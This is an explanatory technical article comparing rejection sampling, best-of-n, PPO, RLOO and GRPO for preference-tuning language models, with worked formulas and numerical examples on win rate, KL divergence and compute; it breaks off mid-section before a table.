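# Rejection sampling, PPO and DPO compared on quality, compute and latency

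## What problem do rejection sampling, PPO and DPO solve?

Rejection sampling, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjust a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers. Finally, they apply these methods, which use judgements about answers to improve the model further. This last stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although neither DPO nor rejection sampling needs a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

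The recipe became widely known through InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, collected comparisons between the model's answers, and trained it with PPO. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

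### From imitation to comparison

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers by raising their probability. The resulting model replies in the right form, but the quality of its answers varies. Asked the same question ten times, it may give a few good answers, several vague ones and one with an invented fact. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) attributes part of this problem to the training objective, which treats important errors, such as made-up facts, the same as unimportant ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. The objective also rewards the model for copying poor examples along with good ones.

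Writing better examples is expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single right answer to write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one. The basic unit of data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The survey gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which a person asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The label is only relative, so both answers in a pair can be wrong, or both right, and the pair still carries information about which is better.

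A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. This makes it a policy, written π(y | x) for the probability of answer y given prompt x. Improving the model means moving probability from worse answers to better ones, and the preference pairs must show which answers are better.

### Turning comparisons into scores

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

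P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 0 between two scores gives a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a score.

A reward model estimates these scores. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, remove the layer that predicts tokens and put in its place a layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. They then train it on the preference pairs with the loss

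loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats the other)

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other answer, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 1.31 when it scores the preferred answer one point lower. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs, which widens the gap where the preferred answer is ahead and narrows or reverses it where the preferred answer is behind.

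The resulting score is imprecise. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on such labels predicted their own labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of labellers left out of training with 69.6% accuracy. Any method that strongly optimizes the score will also optimize for its errors.

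Some tasks can be scored without a reward model. A program can check whether the final answer to a math problem matches the known answer, or whether code passes its tests. These verifiable rewards avoid the noise of human preferences, but they are available only for tasks that a program can check. Results obtained with verifiable rewards may not hold for reward models, and vice versa.

### The shared objective

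With a score in hand, the obvious plan is to make the policy's average score as high as possible. That plan fails with a learned reward model, because the policy can drift towards strange answers that the model scores highly by mistake. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π₀, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

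KL(π, π₀) = the average, over answers sampled from π, of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is zero when the policy and the reference model give every answer the same probability. An answer that the policy produces ten times as often as the reference model adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, each time it comes up. The penalty is therefore heaviest where the policy gives high probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model.

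Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from the same objective as earlier work with PPO:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

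This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive, so the maximum comes where the divergence is zero, which means where π equals π*.

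Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one vague, one adequate and one clear, with invented scores of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities. With β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large, and the weights become 0.6, 16.4 and 298.1.

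| | Score | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Adequate answer | 1 | 30% | 38% | 5.2% |
| Clear answer | 2 | 10% | 34% | 94.6% |
| Average score | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| KL divergence, nats | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.02 |

At β = 1 the adequate answer is still the most likely, although the clear one scores higher, because the reference model gave the adequate answer three times the probability. Always giving the clear answer would score 2 but incur a KL penalty of 2.30 nats, for an objective of −0.30. That is worse than the 0.50 from leaving the model unchanged and well below the optimum of 0.77. At β = 0.25 the same policy reaches 1.42, almost the optimum of 1.44. A small β therefore produces a model that nearly always gives the same answer, which is fine if the scores are right. If the reward model had overrated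 the clear answer, the small β would have raised that answer's probability from 10% to 95% by mistake.

In the formula, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, because Z(x) cancels the constant. It therefore doesn't matter that the Bradley–Terry model leaves the absolute level of the scores undetermined. The optimum also only reweights the reference model's answers, so an answer with zero probability under that model keeps zero probability, and a very rare one needs a very high score to become common.

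No one can use the formula directly on a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. PPO avoids computing the sum by sampling answers from the policy and adjusting their probabilities in limited steps. DPO rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels and the preference pairs train the policy directly. Rejection sampling draws several answers and keeps the one with the best score, which also shifts probability toward higher-scoring answers. It has no β, but the number of draws affects the size of the shift.

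### Scores and training answers

The methods differ in whether they use a separate source of scores and in where their training answers come from. Online DPO, a variant that matters for later comparisons, uses DPO's loss but trains on answers the model generates during training, as PPO does.

| Method | Source of the training signal | Answers used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Reward model or verifier | Sampled from the model at the start of each round |
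| PPO | Reward model or verifier | Sampled from the current policy throughout |
| DPO | Labels on existing pairs | A dataset fixed before training |
| Online DPO | New labels, often from a reward model | Sampled from the current policy throughout |

Answers sampled from the current policy are on-policy data, and a dataset fixed before training is offline data. In practice, the difference is one of degree. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as beginning with samples from the reference model, which people then label, so the data is on-policy at the first step and becomes less so as the policy changes. They add that developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from quite different models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that writers on preference tuning often call data on-policy if it comes from an earlier checkpoint of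 the same model, whereas in reinforcement learning the term requires the current version. The looser usage counts some of DPO's fixed datasets as on-policy, which makes it hard to tell whether PPO's results come from its algorithm or from training on answers sampled from the current policy.

### Two procedures called rejection sampling

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding draws that fail a test. In work on language models, it covers two procedures. In both, the model first samples n answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.

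In best-of-n, the system samples and scores several answers when a user asks a question, then returns the one with the highest score. The model's weights never change, so the next question takes just as much compute. Lambert notes that the more expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also called RAFT, the sampling and scoring happen during training. The developer keeps the best answers and fine-tunes the model on them with the ordinary imitation loss. Afterwards, the model generates only one answer per question.

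Rejection sampling requires very different amounts of compute when used for fine-tuning and when used to answer live queries. With n = 16 answers per prompt, a fine-tuning round on 30,000 prompts generates 480,000 answers once. A service that applies best-of-16 to a million questions a day generates 16 million answers every day and discards 15 million of them. A finding that "rejection sampling" matches PPO therefore means little unless we know which procedure the researchers ran.

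### Quality, training compute and latency

**Quality** has no single measure. The most direct is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare model summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with PPO against a learned reward model, won 61% of the time, while a purely supervised model ten times its size won 43%. A win rate depends on the opponent and on traits such as answer length. The trained models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their win rates against those human-written summaries by about five percentage points. Many later studies replace the human judge with a strong language model, which is cheaper but tends to favour long answers and text like its own.

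Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, don't need a judge but cover only what a program can mark. Lambert also warns that prompt formatting alone can take a model's score from 60% to near zero. Some papers report the reward model's score, which is weak evidence of quality because training aims to raise that score, and it can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse (overoptimisation). Scores from different reward models also can't be compared, because each model has its own arbitrary zero.

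**Training compute** is the amount of calculation needed to produce the final weights, measured in arithmetic operations or in hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs). A fair count includes generating and scoring answers, updating the policy, and training the reward model if there is one. Training time is a separate measure. The reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from late 2025, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs according to Lambert, or about 134,000 GPU-hours. Using twice as many GPUs might have halved the time without reducing the compute.

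**Latency** is the time a user waits between sending a question and receiving the answer. It does not depend on how long training took. PPO, DPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning do not change the network's size, so models trained from the same starting network take the same time per token on the same hardware. Their latency differs only if one has learned to write longer answers. Best-of-n adds latency because the system must complete and score all n answers before choosing one. Even if it generates them all in parallel, the user has to wait for the slowest.

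## How does rejection sampling work, and what does a larger n buy?

Best-of-n and rejection-sampling fine-tuning both select the highest-scoring of n answers. A larger n raises the expected score of the selected answer, but each extra sample adds less than the one before.

### Fine-tuning on the best answers

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, gave the fine-tuning method its other name, which is short for "reward ranked fine-tuning". Their procedure has five steps:

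1. Take a batch of prompts and sample n answers to each from the current model.
2. Score every answer with the reward model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the current model on the kept answers with the ordinary imitation loss.
5. Return to the first step with the updated model, and stop when the average score no longer rises.

They tested it on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, after supervised fine-tuning on a public set of conversations. Each round used 2,048 prompts. The scores came from a learned reward model that matched the human label on about 75% of validation pairs. With n = 8, runs took about 15 to 18 rounds, and the average score of a single answer to an unseen prompt rose from 0.77 to 2.18 over the run.

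In the third step, the developer can instead pool all the answers and keep the k highest-scoring ones overall, rather than the best answer to each prompt. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. The per-prompt rule keeps the best answer to each prompt, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the top five overall leaves out the fifth prompt, whose best answer scores 0.6, and includes a second answer to the third prompt, which scores 0.7.

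Pooling answers across prompts is risky with a learned reward model. The preference pairs used to train it compare answers to the same prompt, so a score of 0.6 on one prompt isn't necessarily worse than 0.7 on another. Selecting answers separately for each prompt avoids this comparison. A verifier's scores mean the same thing on every prompt, but a pooled selection would tend to include mostly easy problems, because those produce the most correct answers.

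The developer also sets the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often, so its answers vary more. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range, with 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Dong and colleagues found that temperature had little effect on the final score. With n = 8, they got 2.20 at a temperature of 0.7 and 2.14 at 1.0. But the model trained at 1.0 wrote more varied text, and raising n to 32 at that temperature increased the score to 2.29.

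None of these settings helps if the reward model doesn't score good answers above bad ones. As a control, Lambert suggests training a second model on answers picked at random from the same samples. If the model trained on the highest-scoring answers does no better than this one, the scores added nothing on those prompts.

### The win rate and KL divergence of best-of-n

We can work out the effect of n from the order of the scores alone. Each answer has a percentile u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower, so an answer with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of them. If no two answers tie, the percentile of a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

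The best of n answers falls below quantile u of the reference model's scores only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n uⁿ⁻¹, the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer. With n = 4, an answer at the top becomes four times as likely, and an answer at the median (u = 0.5) becomes half as likely.

An answer at percentile u beats a fresh sample from the reference model with probability u. Averaging over the winners gives the win rate:

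win rate = ∫₀¹ u × n uⁿ⁻¹ du = n / (n + 1)

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter argument. If best-of-n gets n answers and its opponent gets one, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins one time in n + 1.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners, which equals ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). For the best of n answers, the average of ln u is −1/n, so

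KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table also shows the average winning score for normally distributed scores, measured in standard deviations above the mean.

| n | Win rate over one sample | KL divergence, nats | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |

These win rates are based on scores from the same reward model that picked the winners. A reward model that assigned each answer a fixed random score would produce the same win rates. A person who often disagrees with the reward model will prefer the best-of-16 answer much less than 94% of the time.

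The win rate also flattens partly because the opponent stays the same. By the same counting argument, best-of-64 beats best-of-16 in 80% of comparisons (64 out of 80), the same rate at which best-of-4 beats a single answer. The average score better measures the gain from extra samples.

### Ties and repeated answers

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n samples are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the good answer's probability approaches 100%, double its original value, so the KL divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and rises without limit.

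The win rate also falls short of n/(n + 1), which approaches 100% as n grows. Even a policy that always gives the good answer ties with the reference model half the time, so its win rate is 75% if a tie counts as half a win.

The formulas fail here because they assume that every sample is a new answer with its own score. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. A model is very unlikely to write the same long essay twice, so the formula is almost exact for essays. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model keeps giving the same reply, they found the formula clearly too high even at n of about 20.

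Verifiable rewards often produce ties because every correct answer gets the same score. If a model solves a problem with probability p, best-of-n with a perfect verifier solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 50%, four samples give 94%, and further samples add little.

The error in the KL formula has made best-of-n look worse than it is. Many published comparisons plot win rate or reward against KL divergence and use the formula to calculate the divergence of best-of-n. They therefore overstate how far best-of-n moves from the reference model, so its true curve is at least as good as the published one.

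### Why best-of-n is close to the best trade-off

The optimal policy in the previous section multiplied each answer's probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) derived the policy with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. The win rate is the average percentile, so the formula is the same with the percentile u in place of the score r. Each answer's weight is proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c allows more divergence.

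Best-of-n uses the weight uⁿ⁻¹ = e^((n − 1) ln u). Most winners have u near 1, where ln u is close to u − 1, so the weight is roughly proportional to e^((n − 1)u), which is the ideal form with c = n − 1. Gui and colleagues calculated that best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below the optimum. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the ideal policy with the same divergence wins 67.6%.

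This result applies to win rate. Best-of-n is further from the optimum for average score because it uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. In the earlier example, the vague, adequate and clear answers had scores of 0, 1 and 2 and probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Best-of-4 gives the clear answer 34% of the time and averages 1.21, at a divergence of 0.52 nats. The optimal policy with the same divergence gives the clear answer 45% of the time and averages 1.26. If the clear answer scored 200 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still give it 34% of the time, while the optimal policy would shift much further towards it.

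*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) draws the same distinction. Among methods that can only sample answers and score them, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, but more sophisticated methods do better on expected reward.

Another variant keeps sampling until an answer passes a fixed score, which is closer to what statisticians call rejection sampling. If one answer in 16 passes, this variant takes 16 samples on average and wins 96.9% of comparisons, against 94.1% for best-of-16. Its KL divergence from the reference model is also higher, at 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. Beirami and colleagues conclude that a threshold raises the score more for the same compute, while best-of-n gives the better trade-off between score and KL divergence.

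### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n has only one control, n, and changing it alters both the compute used and the strength of selection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second control, λ. The system samples and scores n answers as before, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score. If there are two answers, scoring 0.9 and 0.8, and λ is 0.1, it returns the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.

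As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. When λ is very large, it picks among the n answers at random, which is the same as sampling once from the reference model. For any fixed λ, the method approaches the optimal policy from the previous section as n grows, with λ in place of β. A developer can therefore generate many answers without strongly favoring the ones with the highest reward, which is useful when the reward model is unreliable.

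Strong selection still needs many samples. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the KL divergence between the optimal policy and soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes about 130 samples at λ = 0.25 and about 55,000 at λ = 0.1.

### Diminishing returns and the limit of the base model

With normally distributed scores, the chance that an answer lands more than t standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among n answers, we expect about one to pass t when n × e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives

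t = √(2 ln n)

The average best score grows at about this rate, although the formula overestimates it for small n, giving 2.35 at n = 16 where the true average is 1.77. The growth is slow. Moving from 4 samples to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.58. Gaining one standard deviation over best-of-16 takes more than 200 samples, and a second takes several thousand.

The same slow growth appears if we translate n into β. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n behaves like the optimal policy with β close to σ/√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Halving β therefore requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 16 to 65,536.

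Fine-tuning shows a similar pattern. At a temperature of 0.85, Dong and colleagues reached final scores of 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33 with 8, 16 and 32 samples per prompt. Each doubling added 0.07 or 0.08, while the whole run at n = 8 gained 1.41. Runs with larger n converged in fewer rounds, about 10 to 12, which offset part of the extra sampling.

The normal distribution also overestimates the gain from a large n, because it has no maximum, whereas a real model's answers have a best one. Selection can't return an answer that the model never samples. An answer with probability p appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the only correct solution to a problem has a probability of 1 in 10,000, 16 samples include it 0.16% of the time, 64 samples include it 0.64% of the time, and even 10,000 samples include it only 63% of the time.

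Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has five possible answers, the best of which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The divergence from the reference model levels off early because best-of-n soon settles on the best of the four common answers. It rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare answer begins to appear. Someone who tested this model only up to n = 1,000 could easily conclude that it had no better answer.

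### What repeated rounds add

Fine-tuning can get past this limit because each round samples from an improved model. Suppose the model learns to imitate the best-of-n answers perfectly. After one round, the chance that a single answer falls below percentile u of the original model's answers is uⁿ. The next round takes the best of n such answers, so the chance becomes (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u to the power n². After k rounds, a single answer is as good as the best of nᵏ answers from the original model.

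Three rounds with n = 16 would thus match best-of-4,096 with only 48 answers per prompt. The probability of the 1-in-10,000 solution would rise from 0.01% to 0.16% after one round, 2.5% after two and 34% after three.

Real training can't follow this calculation on a single prompt, because 16 samples will almost never include the rare solution for the model to copy. The model has to learn across prompts instead. If a good habit, such as checking a calculation, appears in 1 in 10,000 answers and always earns the top score, about three of the 2,048 winners in the first round will show it. Training on those three can make the habit slightly more common on other prompts, so the next round has more examples to select.

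Actual runs have fallen well short of the ideal. Before training, the best of eight answers from the model used by Dong and colleagues scored 2.91 on average at a temperature of 0.85. By the end of many rounds of fine-tuning, a single answer scored only 2.18, although it needed one sample per question instead of eight. The best-of-8 score also rose during training, so later rounds had better answers to train on.

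Part of the shortfall comes from the imitation loss, which uses only the winning answer and discards the other n − 1. When Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on best-of-8 answers from its starting checkpoint, it improved only marginally. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that drawing new answers from the updated model was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting checkpoint.

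Each round also increases the KL divergence. In the ideal case with n = 16, it reaches 1.84 nats after one round, 4.5 after two and 7.3 after three. By then the model produces many answers that the original model would almost never have given, and a reward model trained on the original's answers may score them inaccurately.

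## How does PPO train a model on its own answers?

Like rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO samples answers from the model and scores them, but it trains on all of them. It raises the probability of answers that score better than expected and lowers the probability of those that score worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented the method for simulated robots and Atari games, where a policy chooses one action after another and collects rewards. In a language model, each token yₜ is an action, and the state sₜ in which the model chooses it is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

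### One iteration

PPO training repeats six steps:

1. The policy writes an answer, or rollout, to each prompt in a batch, and the system records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The system subtracts a KL penalty at each token.
4. A value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come.
5. The system compares the actual rewards with these predictions, which gives each token an advantage.
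6. The policy and the value model take one or more gradient steps, and the next iteration starts with new answers.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used open models to reproduce the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues. They sampled a million answers per run, 512 in each iteration, so a run took about 2,000 iterations.

### Rewards and advantages for single tokens

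PPO adds the reward model's score to the reward of the last token, and every token carries its own KL penalty:

reward at token t = −β × ln(π(yₜ | sₜ) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ)), plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

If the policy gives a token a probability of 20% and the reference model gives it 10%, the penalty for that token is β × ln(0.2 / 0.1), or about β × 0.69. Over a whole answer, the logarithms add up to ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). The average total reward is therefore the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which is the shared objective from the first section.

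The value model's prediction V(sₜ) is the total reward it expects from token t onwards. The simplest advantage is the difference between the outcome and the prediction:

Aₜ = (sum of rewards from token t onwards) − V(sₜ)

This estimate is noisy, because it depends on everything the model happened to write after token t. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which relies partly on later predictions:

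δₜ = reward at t + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

δₜ measures how much a single token changed the expected result. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when a solution takes a wrong step, that step gets a δ of about −0.5. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the formula becomes the simple difference above. With λ = 0, only the next prediction counts, so any error in the value model directly affects the advantage. With the common choice of λ = 0.95, the final score has a direct weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, for a token 100 places before the end, and the value model supplies the rest of the signal.

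### The clipped objective

The basic policy-gradient method changes the weights so as to raise ln π(yₜ | sₜ) in proportion to Aₜ. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Sampling answers is slow, so PPO can take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO tracks the change with a probability ratio:

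ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ)

Unlike the frozen reference model π₀, the old policy π_old is a snapshot that PPO renews at the start of each iteration. The policy maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρₜ × Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ)

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε by replacing any value outside that range with the nearer limit. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

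In the earlier example, the vague, adequate and clear answers have scores of 0, 1 and 2 and probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. For simplicity, assume each answer is a single token. The average score is 0.5, so an accurate value model predicts 0.5 before the policy answers. In the first iteration, the policy equals the reference model, so the KL penalty is zero. The clear answer therefore has an advantage of +1.5, and the vague one has −0.5.

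| Answer | Old → new probability | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Minimum | Remaining push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10% → 11% | 1.1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | Up |
| Clear | 10% → 15% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.80 | 1.80 | None |
| Vague | 60% → 54% | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | Down |
| Vague | 60% → 30% | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.40 | None |
| Vague | 60% → 78% | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | Down |

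The objective increases as the clear answer's probability rises to 12% and as the vague answer's falls to 48%. Beyond either point it is flat, so the gradient for that answer is zero. The last row shows why the objective takes a minimum. If an update has raised the vague answer's probability, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

The probability ratio can still move outside the clipping range. One large step can overshoot it, and updates for other tokens can move a token's probability after its own gradient has stopped. Clipping has no effect if the policy takes only one step per batch, because the ratio is then exactly 1 when the system computes the gradient. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used one step per batch by default.

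The evidence for clipping depends on the task. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored each variant so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best fixed KL penalty averaged 0.72, and a version with neither averaged −0.39, worse than random. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that with language models and a learned reward model, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. They think this is because a fine-tuned language model already gives most of its probability to a few sensible tokens, whereas a robot policy starts from random weights.

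### Lowering the probability of poor answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning lowers the probability of a discarded answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of the selected ones. In the example, there is a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that all four samples are vague. In that case, rejection sampling picks one of them and makes it more likely, while PPO gives all four an advantage of −0.5 and makes them less likely.

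The standard also rises during training. Once the policy's average score reaches 1.5, an accurate value model predicts 1.5, so the adequate answer has an advantage of −0.5. PPO then lowers that answer's probability, which it had raised at the start of training.

### The four models

| Model | During PPO | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | Writes the answers; the only model needed afterwards |
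| Reference model | Frozen | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Frozen | Scores finished answers |
| Value model | Trained | Predicts the reward still to come at each token |

With verifiable rewards, a verifier replaces the reward model. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, which adds considerably to PPO's memory use. The reward model scores a given answer the same way throughout training, but the value model has to keep learning because it estimates the expected score of a half-written answer, which depends on how well the current policy would finish it.

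### Settings that keep training stable

**The value model's starting weights** matter because errors in its predictions cause errors in the advantages. Ouyang and colleagues started the value model from the reward model, and many later implementations did the same. But a reward model is trained only on its output at the end of an answer. Huang and colleagues found that its outputs before the end were almost always negative. In one example, the output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. A value model that starts from these weights initially underrates unfinished answers.

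Huang and colleagues still trained successfully on summaries of at most 53 tokens, but on long chains of reasoning the same choice can make training fail. *VAPO* (2025) attributes collapsed answer lengths and worse performance to this choice, and recommends training the value model on its own before PPO begins. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, describes how this works in VC-PPO, an earlier variant, where the policy stays frozen while the value model learns from the actual final rewards. During PPO, the value model learns with λ = 1, so that the final reward reaches it undiminished even in very long answers, while the policy learns with λ = 0.95.

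The value model must also keep up with the policy. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which documents an open-source training framework, lists a higher learning rate for the value model and an initial period in which only the value model trains. When Ivison and colleagues sampled 512 answers at once and took eight gradient steps on them, using predictions from the start of the batch, training became unstable because the value model did not learn fast enough. Recomputing the predictions before each step fixed the problem.

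**Advantage normalisation** subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation. This keeps updates similar in size even though reward models differ widely in the range of their scores. Ivison and colleagues normalised advantages but not rewards, and found training robust to different score ranges.

**A penalty for truncated answers** applies when the policy reaches the length limit before finishing. The reward model has learned to score only complete answers, so its score for a truncated one means little. Huang and colleagues replaced that score with −1, and Ivison and colleagues used −10. The penalty also teaches the policy to finish within the limit.

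**The coefficient β** of the KL penalty has to suit the reward model. Ivison and colleagues used 0.05 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. With a 70-billion-parameter one, they got better results at 0.0325, probably because a better reward model is harder to exploit.

A β that works in one run can fail in another. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 throughout, but two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. The penalties were only 2.5 and 4.25 points, less than the rise in the reward model's score. The summaries degenerated into strings of words without spaces, and a GPT judge preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time.

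The penalty also adds up over tokens, so it tends to be larger for longer answers. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that this can stop a model from learning to reason at length.

### RLOO and GRPO

The value model is the hardest part of PPO to train. Two popular simplifications drop it. Instead, they sample several answers to each prompt and estimate each answer's expected score from the scores of the others.

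REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method from 1992. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each of k answers with the average of the others:

advantage of answer i = Rᵢ − (average R of the other k − 1 answers)

R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole answer. Ahmadian and colleagues, who brought RLOO to language models, also dropped GAE, the probability ratio and clipping, and treated the whole answer as a single action. They reasoned that the reward model scores only complete answers, so estimating the value of partial ones adds error for little benefit. Their tests of PPO supported this. Each time they raised λ, going from 0 to 1, training relied less on the value model's later predictions and the final reward increased.

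*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It includes the answer itself in the average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7% after GRPO training with 64 sampled answers per question, scored by a learned reward model.

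Suppose the model in our example writes one clear, one adequate and two vague answers. The group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83. If we ignore the KL penalty, the methods treat the answers as follows:

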